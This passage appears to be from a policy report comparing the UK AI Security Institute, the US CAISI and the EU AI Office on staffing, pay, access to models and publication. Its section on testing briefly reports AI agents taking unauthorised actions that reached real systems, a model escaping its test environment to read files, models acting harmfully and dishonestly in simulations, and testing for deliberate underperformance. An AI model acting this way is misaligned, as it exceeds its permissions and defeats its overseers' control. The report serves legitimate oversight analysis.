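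Hiring without open competition also risks favouritism, especially in a small field like AI safety, where many researchers know each other. AISI can establish in interviews that a candidate is competent, but without advertising the job it cannot tell whether a better one would have applied. In 2024 the Commission reviewed appointments by exception after several attracted public attention following that summer's general election. It was largely satisfied, though it found that departments had occasionally failed to justify an appointment or its length. It told them to record how they had found each person and why a competition was impossible. AISI advertises many posts openly, but there is no published count of how many staff it hired by each route, because the Commission's list leaves out anyone below the director threshold.

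The Commission's independence gives AISI some protection from its host. Ministers cannot grant or cancel a class approval, and special advisers, who are ministers' political appointees, may not take part in recruiting civil servants. However, AISI cannot apply for an approval itself. The Commission describes the allowance as DSIT's, so the Cabinet Office presumably had to take it over or ask for a new one after July 2026. The Commission's 2024–25 recruitment audit rated DSIT "fair" and the Cabinet Office "needs improvement", the lowest rating it gave any organisation that year. The audit covers the Cabinet Office's recruitment before AISI arrived, but it suggests that AISI moved to a host with a weaker record on the rules to which it most needs exceptions.

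### A £105,000 payslip

While it was part of DSIT, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised a salary of £105,000 for its *Head of Cyber and Autonomous Systems*, who leads its technical work on cyber attacks and autonomous AI. The salary consisted of £58,040 in base pay and a "technical talent allowance" of £46,960. The employee receives both in the same monthly pay and can spend the allowance on anything. The post is outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data jobs, which AISI considers too general for specialists in frontier AI.

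The division affects the pension because, according to AISI's careers page, the employer's 28.97% contribution applies only to base pay. The main civil service scheme adds 2.32% of a member's pensionable pay to their annual pension for each year they work. The table compares what this employee gets with what they would get if their whole salary were pensionable.

| | Base pay counts | Whole salary counts |
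|---|---|---|
| Pensionable pay | £58,040 | £105,000 |
| Employer contribution (28.97%) | £16,814 | £30,418 |
| Annual pension earned in one year (2.32%) | £1,347 | £2,436 |

The advertisement promised a contribution of £30,418, calculated on the whole salary. This conflicts with AISI's careers page and with a newer recruitment notice, the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*. The higher figure probably came from a standard form that applies the percentage to whatever salary a department enters. A candidate who relied on it would have overvalued the offer by about £13,600 a year.

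The newer notice gives the whole technical pay scale. The last column applies the 28.97% contribution to the base pay at each level.

| Level | Total salary | Base pay | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
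| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the total. A person promoted from level 6 to level 7 gets a rise of £10,000 to £20,000, all of it in allowance, and earns no more pension than before.

AISI pays nearly half the salary as an allowance that carries no pension, which is a sensible use of money for recruitment. A researcher of 28 who expects to stay two or three years is likely to care more about salary now than about a pension decades away. Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, covered a report that proposed a similar arrangement, in which government technologists could give up employer pension contributions in return for higher salaries. The same report called it "unrealistic" for government to match private pay. Even at level 7, AISI's salary and pension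 contribution total about £167,000, well below the salaries in Anthropic's advertisements.

The allowance makes it hard for staff to move from AISI to another part of government, where an ordinary post at the same grade pays roughly the base salary. The head of cyber would lose about £47,000, or 45% of total pay, and a level 7 researcher would lose 49%. Few people will accept such a cut to advise a regulator or run a technical team in the Home Office, although the government needs people there who understand what AISI's tests mean. Staff can keep their income only by staying at AISI or moving to a company. Moving to AISI on loan is also complicated, because civil servants need their home department's agreement before they apply and must then settle the terms with both departments, including the grade to which they will return.

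Pay frustrates technical staff, and GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* names rigid promotion structures as another source of frustration. Levels in AISI's pay scale reflect the scope of the role as well as experience, so the unit can reward a good scientist without making them a manager. Some scientists probably value this as much as the money.

### Staff numbers and turnover at AISI

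AISI has more than 100 technical staff out of a total of about 250. It does not appear to publish its turnover rate or time to hire, so it is impossible to say whether the special arrangements keep people as well as they attract them. Its careers page quotes two researchers praising the unit, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, and lists them as its former chief scientist and former research director. According to AISI, their successors include a former Google DeepMind scientist and an Oxford professor who still leads a university laboratory. Two senior departures from a young organisation are weak evidence about retention among the rest of the technical staff, and AISI clearly found able replacements.

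Since August 2026, the Civil Service Commission's monthly figures have shown how long it takes to process requests for exceptions, according to its news page. These figures will show the Commission's share of any delay. The time AISI and its department spend preparing a case, interviewing candidates and checking their backgrounds will remain unknown unless AISI publishes it.

AISI also has to grow while its host department is shrinking. The National Audit Office found that the Cabinet Office cut its headcount by 1,225 during 2025. *Cabinet Office headcount drops by 13% in one quarter* (Markson, 2026) reports that much of the fall came late in the year, when full-time equivalent staff dropped from 6,190 to 5,390 in three months. The department had offered staff money to leave and planned to shrink its core workforce. AISI's 250 people would amount to nearly 5% of the December total. All 17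 main departments have promised workforce savings up to 2028–29, while the audit office urges them to secure specialist AI skills. An official who has to meet a headcount target may find it awkward to approve another 50 researchers, even if everyone agrees that the government needs them.

### The United States

NIST has long had more freedom over staff than most American agencies. In 1988 it began an experiment, since made permanent, that replaced the standard federal grades with a few broad pay bands and tied rises more closely to performance. In December 2023 the federal personnel office also let agencies across government use direct hire for AI jobs. Agencies must still advertise these jobs, but they can appoint any qualified applicant without ranking the candidates or giving preference to military veterans. Direct hires can be permanent from the first day, unlike staff AISI appoints by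 exception.

The American pay ceiling is similar to the British one. In 2025, most federal scientists could earn no more than $195,200, or roughly £150,000. Agencies could seek permission to pay up to $250,600 for a small number of critical posts. Both limits are low compared with what the same researcher could earn in San Francisco.

These powers help NIST hire people but gave new staff little security in 2025. That February, American news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, including staff of its AI unit. In March it dismissed just over 70 across the agency, and others left under a government-wide offer of paid resignation. New federal employees usually serve a year or two of probation, with few rights of appeal. NIST's AI unit had done most of its hiring in 2024, so its staff were unusually vulnerable to dismissal. There appears to be no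 public count of how many the unit lost, and CAISI does not publish regular figures for staff numbers, time to hire or turnover.

In a letter of 19 February 2026 to NIST's acting head, the House Science Committee Democrats (2026) asked about a reported three-year limit on foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at NIST. A doctorate usually takes longer than that, so such a limit would prevent foreign students from finishing one there. A local news report cited in the letter also described a system that ranked researchers by the risk associated with their country and required approval even for those rated "low risk". The two members of Congress who signed the letter called the policy "rumored" and complained that NIST had not answered questions their staff sent in January.

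The letter does not mention CAISI, and a limit on students and visitors would not directly change who can hold a federal job, since most federal jobs are already reserved for citizens. The limit could still reduce the number of experts around the unit. According to figures in the letter, foreign-born people made up more than half of doctorate holders working in computing and mathematics in the United States in 2021. The letter also asked whether NIST had changed any cooperative research agreements because of the policy. CAISI uses such agreements to work with AI companies.

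British practice is more open, though less consistently than AISI's careers page implies. The page offers visas for technical roles, but the advertisement for the head of cyber, a senior technical post, ruled out visa sponsorship and listed the standard civil service nationality groups, which exclude Americans without British residence rights. Which rule applies seems to depend on how AISI advertises the job.

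### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission has less room than either government to pay AI specialists more. EU legislation fixes the grades and pay of its staff, so officials cannot create a talent allowance for one office. The AI Office recruited many of its first technology specialists as contract agents, who can normally stay at the Commission for no more than six years. They start on roughly €4,000 to €6,000 a month before tax and allowances. Even the upper figure, about £62,000 a year, is slightly less than AISI's lowest technical salary. Lower EU taxes and a 16% allowance for many staff from abroad narrow the difference.

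Candidates must normally be EU citizens, which rules out most researchers from Britain and the United States, where the leading Western AI companies do much of their hiring. To become a permanent official, a candidate must usually pass an EU-wide competition that can take a year or more. AISI's two-year contracts look less restrictive by comparison.

When the Commission launched the AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. That number includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so it is not comparable with AISI's count of technical staff. The Commission does not appear to publish regular figures for the office's vacancies, time to hire or turnover.

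### Whether a statutory body would be freer

Turning AISI into an executive agency would change almost nothing about hiring, because the *Recruitment Principles* apply to executive agencies in the same way as to ministries. They also apply to any other organisation that employs civil servants, including some statutory bodies such as the Office for Budget Responsibility.

A statutory body that employed its own staff outside the civil service would gain more, because it could appoint a researcher permanently without asking the Commission, and nobody would have to leave or compete again after two years. However, its staff could no longer apply for jobs open only to civil servants unless the Commission accredited the body. To be accredited, a body has to show that its recruitment policies broadly follow the civil service's principles. The Commission accredited 7 new bodies in 2024–25 and renewed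 45, while three lost their status because they could not produce suitable documents. An independent testing unit would therefore struggle to combine very fast hiring with easy movement into the rest of government.

The government's annual pay guidance and the Treasury's rules on senior pay cover many arm's-length bodies as well as ministries. In 2018 the Treasury's rules required a minister's approval for most new salaries of £150,000 or more. AISI's salary ceiling of £145,000 may have been set to stay below that threshold. Parliament could exempt a new body from pay controls, or ministers could agree to higher limits for it, but ministers could also raise AISI's allowance without moving it.

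Higher salaries would still need funding. Paying 100 researchers £105,000 each costs £10.5 million a year before pensions and taxes. At £260,000, the bottom of the range in Anthropic's research engineer advertisement, the same 100 would cost £26 million. A statutory body on a fixed grant would have to take the extra £15.5 million from its computing budget or employ fewer researchers.

NIST's experience is also a reason not to rely on legal status to keep staff. The agency is statutory, but its employees were still part of the federal workforce and subject to the 2025 cuts. A founding law would protect AISI's researchers from similar dismissals only if it also made AISI their employer and let its own board make workforce decisions.

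## Access to companies' models, secret intelligence and ministers

The best argument for accepting a ministry's rules on contracts, hiring and pay is that a team inside government may get companies' unreleased models, secret intelligence and the attention of ministers, all of which an outside laboratory finds hard to get. Sometimes the team gets them because it sits in a ministry, and sometimes only because companies and officials trust it as part of the state.

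### The testing agreements

CAISI has agreements with five companies. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024. CAISI had renegotiated those two to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI action plan by the time it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. No law requires a company to act on the test results.

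AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years under its own voluntary arrangements, according to an answer from the minister for AI reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government will not say which models were tested. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

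To test a model well, testers need more access than a customer has. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes work in 2025 for which developers gave the two governments "deep system access". Such access lets testers study how a company's safeguards work and try versions of a model with some safeguards switched off. That year CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

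Deep access also makes accidents more serious. In 122 cyber tests over four days in July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents reached real systems, although AISI found no resulting harm. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* links the risk to internet access, tools, credentials and reduced safeguards, which also make such tests realistic. Anthropic later paused some of its outside cyber evaluations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

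Companies have practical reasons to cooperate. Expert testing can find faults before customers or attackers do, and ministers say that AISI's findings have led companies to change models before release (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*). Any sufficiently skilled tester could provide this, but only a government body can also offer good relations with a government that might otherwise legislate.

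### Credits in system cards

System cards, the reports on abilities, risks and safeguards that companies publish with new models, are the best public record of who tested what. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared two of them, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Each listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by America's CAISI.

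The contrast is less stark in other cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, has one section on CAISI's cyber tests and another on AISI's. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports AISI's tests on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The table lists some of the outside testing that five cards report.

| Model | Outside testing reported in the card |
|---|---|
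| GPT-5.5 | CAISI, AISI and the security company Irregular on cyber attacks; Apollo Research on deliberate underperformance |
| GPT-5.6 | Several vulnerabilities found by AISI, none by CAISI (Transformer) |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Several vulnerabilities found by AISI, none by CAISI (Transformer); METR on automated AI research |
| Claude Opus 5 | AISI on a cyber range |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | An unnamed partner, which saw the model break out of its test environment to read files |

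Credits are an imperfect measure of access. The company writes the card and decides whom to credit, and a government unit may prefer not to appear in it, especially if its results are classified. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline in June, yet Transformer found no vulnerabilities attributed to CAISI in the card. The cards are better evidence that AISI produces findings companies can use and are willing to publish.

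A tester does not have to belong to a government. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic reported that METR's tests of Mythos 5 agreed with its own conclusion that the model was still well below the company's human engineers at AI research. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning, most of which ordinary users cannot see. Irregular and Apollo Research are private testers too. A company can protect its secrets with a confidentiality agreement whether the tester is a ministry or a charity, so a unit does not have to be inside a department to get unreleased models. AISI's advantage here may instead be its size, since few private evaluators have 100 technical staff to spread across cyber attacks, biology and safeguards.

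### The month without Mythos 5.1

AISI's access depends on foreign governments as well as companies. On 9 September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to put US reviews first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

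The official also said that this had been American policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Mythos 5, which the government had also restricted to selected American organisations. In September a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). The restriction therefore affected one company's model more than the other's.

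On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The 17-day gap that Cavanaugh and Camilleri give matches the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 had become public 15 days before the first report, so the gap for that model was at least 32 days. The loss mattered because Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's own simulations. That was down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and the company warned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models.

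Moving AISI out of the Cabinet Office would not have prevented any of this, because the White House objected to a foreign tester, not to AISI's legal form. An American non-profit would have been better placed. On the day Kelly's report appeared, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI (Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026)). AISI's position within the British state may have helped end the restriction, since a prime minister can raise the subject with a president. Andy Burnham met Donald Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, but there is no public evidence that their meeting led to the reversal.

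A legal power to demand access to companies' models would make more difference than moving AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, lists the lack of such a power among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Parliament could give the power to the Cabinet Office for AISI to use, or to a new statutory body. Either would find it difficult to enforce, because most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. In August the minister for AI defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation.

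### Secret intelligence

Testers need secret information most when they have to judge whether a dangerous answer is correct. If a model suggests a way round a difficult step in making a weapon, a tester who does not know the true answer cannot tell whether the suggestion would work, and the specialists who do know cannot discuss it with anyone who lacks clearance. Companies have the same problem. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to do also helps testers choose realistic tests.

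In Britain, an organisation has to sponsor a person's application for security clearance, and a cleared person still needs a reason to see a document and a secure place to read it. The Cabinet Office can provide all of this for AISI. A private evaluator normally needs a government contract involving secret material before its staff can get clearance, so it is hard for the evaluator to start work on a problem that officials have not yet thought of.

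AISI's links with the intelligence agencies are partly personal. Transformer reports that AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and that a former GCHQ chief AI officer became AISI's interim director in September 2025. Someone with that background would know what GCHQ holds and whom to ask for it. But neither organisation publishes an account of what they share, so outsiders cannot tell how much the relationship improves AISI's tests.

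The American arrangement is more formal. In November 2024 NIST's AI unit, now CAISI, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. The original members came from the departments of Defense (including the National Security Agency), Energy (including ten of its laboratories), Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. The taskforce can test models in classified settings, while CAISI's own list of tasks refers to unclassified evaluations. A nuclear weapons designer can therefore examine a model's answer without CAISI having to employ the designer or hold the classified information itself.

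Access to secret intelligence is an advantage of being in government, but it does not depend on being in a ministry. Consortia outside the civil service run and staff Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear warheads. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is a statutory body, and its inspectors handle classified information about security at nuclear sites. A separate AI testing body could also handle classified information if the government sponsored its staff for security clearance and paid for secure premises. Setting this up and winning the intelligence agencies' trust would take time, so AISI would probably lose some access for a while if it left the Cabinet Office.

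### The Prime Minister's adviser

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Prime Minister could therefore hear about a worrying test result from someone who understood how AISI had run the test. The Cabinet Office described both roles as full-time. As adviser, she worked on national security, public services and economic growth, including a deal with Ukraine and the creation of AI Growth Zones, areas that the government has chosen for data centres.

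Leung already held both roles while AISI was part of DSIT, so she had access to the Prime Minister without AISI being in the ministry that supports him. But he had to be able to employ her and trust her with confidential advice. An outside scientist can also advise a prime minister, but would find it harder to run a testing programme at the same time without seeming to represent an interest group.

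This arrangement was weak because it depended on one person. Leung gave up both posts for personal reasons, and the government said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course". Nothing required the successor to come from AISI. Leung's current posts at AISI and the AI Taskforce preserve part of the link. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also has experience in Downing Street, having advised the then Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, on AI.

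### The letter of 29 November 2026

The clearest example of AISI's access to ministers came two months later, on Sunday 29 November, when de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. They wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work on much more capable systems. AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the directors thought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

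The next day Burnham read the letter's conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. It said that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the directors had described this conclusion as highly uncertain (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). AISI published the letter that afternoon at his request. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

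Few outside bodies could get a prime minister to repeat their technical judgement to Parliament within a day, but the letter probably did not cause the whole response. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, before the date of the letter, and his office referred to conversations with AISI over several days. Officials are unlikely to have devised a Cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 overnight. The letter looks like a written record of advice that Burnham had already heard and wanted the public to see. AISI arguably had more useful influence this way, because its scientists were part of the discussion before the government settled its position.

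Other events that month also made AI a higher priority. A cyber attack, which Burnham said AI had assisted, had forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before. The Bank of England, a statutory body, had also warned about risks from frontier models that week. A separate body can therefore be heard if it has enough standing, but AISI has had only three years to acquire it, compared with the Bank's more than three centuries.

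AISI's closeness to ministers does not give Parliament the same access. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request to meet AISI was still unconfirmed after almost two months. He was due to give evidence on 13 October beside Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, according to the agenda for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Civil servants speak to such committees on behalf of their ministers, whereas the head of a statutory body can usually speak for the body itself. MPs might therefore learn more from a separate institute, even if it had less contact with the Prime Minister.

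### Why CAISI had less influence

CAISI's experience suggests that placing a unit inside a department does not guarantee it influence. In June 2026 its host, the Commerce Department, imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decision. Its director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and his staff appear to have tested it, but their evaluations seem to have had little effect. The seven officials Politico named as taking part in the early discussions included the Commerce Secretary and one of his under secretaries, but nobody from CAISI or NIST. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the government had acted.

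The Commerce Department had also removed details of CAISI's three newest testing agreements from its website in May. CAISI kept its access to models throughout this period, and TRAINS gave it a way to get classified expertise. But it lacked people with authority who wanted its advice before they made decisions.

Resources and commercial interests explain part of the difference between the two units. According to Transformer, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it can produce more findings and send more people to meetings. American ministers also have far more at stake commercially when they restrict a model, because the leading companies are American. Position within the government probably matters as well. Fall has to go through NIST and then the Commerce Secretary to reach the President, whereas AISI's chief technology officer worked directly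 for the Prime Minister.

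## Who decides what is tested, what is published and who leads

A government can steer an embedded unit without altering its test results by changing its remit, deciding which findings are published, or replacing its leader. The British and American governments each rewrote their unit's remit in 2025. In 2026, American officials also restricted what CAISI published and dropped its new director within days, though much of what is known about who gave the orders comes from anonymous sources.

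### The renamings of 2025

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Mark Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that it also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. DSIT announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although its 2023 founding document had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things it would test.

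Kyle said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, objected. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, accepted that governments must deal with national security and crime, but he complained that ministers had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope without a clear plan for anyone else to study it.

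If AISI's scientists already spent most of their time on cyber attacks and weapons, the new remit would have changed little of their current work. It would still have affected what they could propose next, because a manager could now turn down a study of bias by citing a ministerial announcement.

The American change came in June 2025, when the US Department of Commerce created CAISI. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI and told it to look for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in rival countries' systems. References to safety had already begun to disappear by March, when Wired reported that NIST's new instructions to the institute's outside research partners had dropped "AI safety"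 and "AI fairness" and asked for help reducing "ideological bias".

Axios noted that CAISI kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the job of checking Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions. Within six months of one government telling its testers to leave speech alone, the other had told its own to study it, though only in Chinese models. Neither government needed a vote in the legislature or the scientists' agreement to give these instructions.

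CAISI's latest name, which includes "Super Intelligence", is much weaker evidence of what it does, because federal bodies have been adopting the term generally. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extended the change to diplomats' emails, speeches and job titles.

### The deleted announcement

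On 5 May 2026 NIST announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also disclosed that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that companies had not yet released.

By the afternoon of Monday 11 May the page was gone. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's home page. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The full text survives because NIST had already emailed the announcement to its subscribers. The agreements remained in force.

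Unnamed sources later explained the deletion. In CNN's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, Gold wrote that the White House had asked for it because the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why. The two accounts are consistent if only senior officials heard the reason.

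### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May but cancelled the signing at the last minute, saying he feared the order might weaken America's advantage. The Next Web reports that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. The order he signed on 2 June does not mention CAISI.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put three other bodies in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It gave them 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. A model that passes a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government such models up to 30 days before releasing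 them to other trusted partners.

The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, on this work. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the order's list of officials to consult on that decision includes neither Commerce nor NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left unclear which organisations should do the technical work and with what resources. CAISI therefore kept its agreements and staff while other agencies gained official responsibility for much of its subject.

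The order did not require CAISI to stop testing or publishing. It covered only cyber abilities, so it was no reason to withhold results on biology, chemistry or Chinese censorship.

### The reported order to stop publishing

A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and he works in the White House, not the Commerce Department. CAISI was expected to continue its tests for use inside government. Asked about the story, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

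Gold's sources also said the White House had told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. That would have damaged its work more than a ban on reports, because a testing unit that cannot attend meetings has few ways to tell other officials what it has found. No written version of either instruction is public.

At least one evaluation did appear afterwards. On 23 July, NIST published a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyber attacks, including a test of whether the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on an earlier Moonshot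 model, had also covered software engineering, science and mathematics.

The Kimi K3 report suggests that the ban either had exceptions or had loosened by July. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, contained no American company's secrets, and the AI Security Institute had already announced that it would test the model once the public could download it, so keeping CAISI's name off the results would have hidden very little. In November ABC News said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That is probably too broad, since NIST released the unit's draft guidance on uplift studies later that month. The evidence better supports a halt to most reports on particular models.

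Ro Khanna, who leads the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, objected to the narrower scope in a letter of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked Lutnick to justify the deleted page and the block on reports. He also objected that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, although under the President's own plan it was to study both and publish where appropriate. He asked for answers by 1 September.

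### Security and Senator Budd's reply

The case for secrecy is serious. When a public report states that a model can write working attacks, criminals learn which model to use and foreign governments learn how far American companies have advanced. A test may also use software flaws known only to an intelligence agency, so even the score could reveal secret information. These concerns had become urgent by May 2026. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Some national security officials concluded that intelligence agencies should test such models before release.

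Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with intelligence agencies and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. Some people in the administration told CNN that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted much of the security case in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology, but he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings and that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe products.

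Budd's examples are well chosen because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Attackers can find out for themselves what the models do, so secrecy mainly keeps the information from people with less time or skill. The security case for secrecy is much stronger for an unreleased American model, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about test results. A general ban on publication would therefore mainly have kept from the public the reports that least needed to be secret. The government could have addressed most of the security concern by reviewing each report, removing details that would help an attacker, and delaying publication until companies had fixed the flaws.

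Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the government's own decisions. In August the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, asked whether a company could still be liable for a false safety claim after the government had approved its model. It urged the administration to stop developing its testing framework in private.

### What AISI may publish

AISI publishes far more than CAISI, but there appears to be no public rule on who approves its reports. *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's June 2026 advertisement for its director, divides the leadership between two people and gives neither the final say over publication. The Civil Service Management Code requires civil servants to get clearance before they publish anything that draws on official information, so formal authority rests with the department. In practice, AISI's leaders presumably clear most technical papers, and ministers'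 offices hear in advance about those likely to make news.

In February 2024, the institute described its testing methods and set out what it would withhold. It keeps the details of its tests confidential so that developers cannot train for them. It publishes selected results, leaving out companies' secrets and anything that might harm national security. These grounds are reasonable but broad enough to cover a result that is merely embarrassing, and an outsider cannot tell why a particular result was withheld.

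AISI finds it easiest to be open about models that anyone can download. In July 2026 it published cyber results for two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and compared them with internal tests from 2025. Results for closed models depend more on the developer's cooperation, which is one reason so many first appear in developers' system cards.

Ministers can also order more openness. AISI published its directors' warning letter of 29 November at the Prime Minister's request. That was good for public debate, but a prime minister with this power can also withhold the next letter.

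Elections also limit what AISI can publish. In the weeks before a general election, civil servants avoid announcements that could influence the campaign or distract from it. Under Cabinet Office guidance for the 2024 pre-election period, which lasted almost six weeks, regular official statistics came out as planned, but departments were to hold back one-off statistical releases unless they had already announced the exact date. AISI's reports are not official statistics, but similar caution would often delay them, because AI companies decide when new models come out and the institute can rarely fix a publication date in advance. AISI could still test models and warn ministers or the company privately, and an urgent danger would probably justify a public warning. Turning AISI into a separate public body would not remove the limit, since the guidance also covers arm's-length bodies.

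### Two directors in four months

Leadership changes had disrupted the American unit before 2026. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, when NIST also had no permanent head, according to Fortune (2025).

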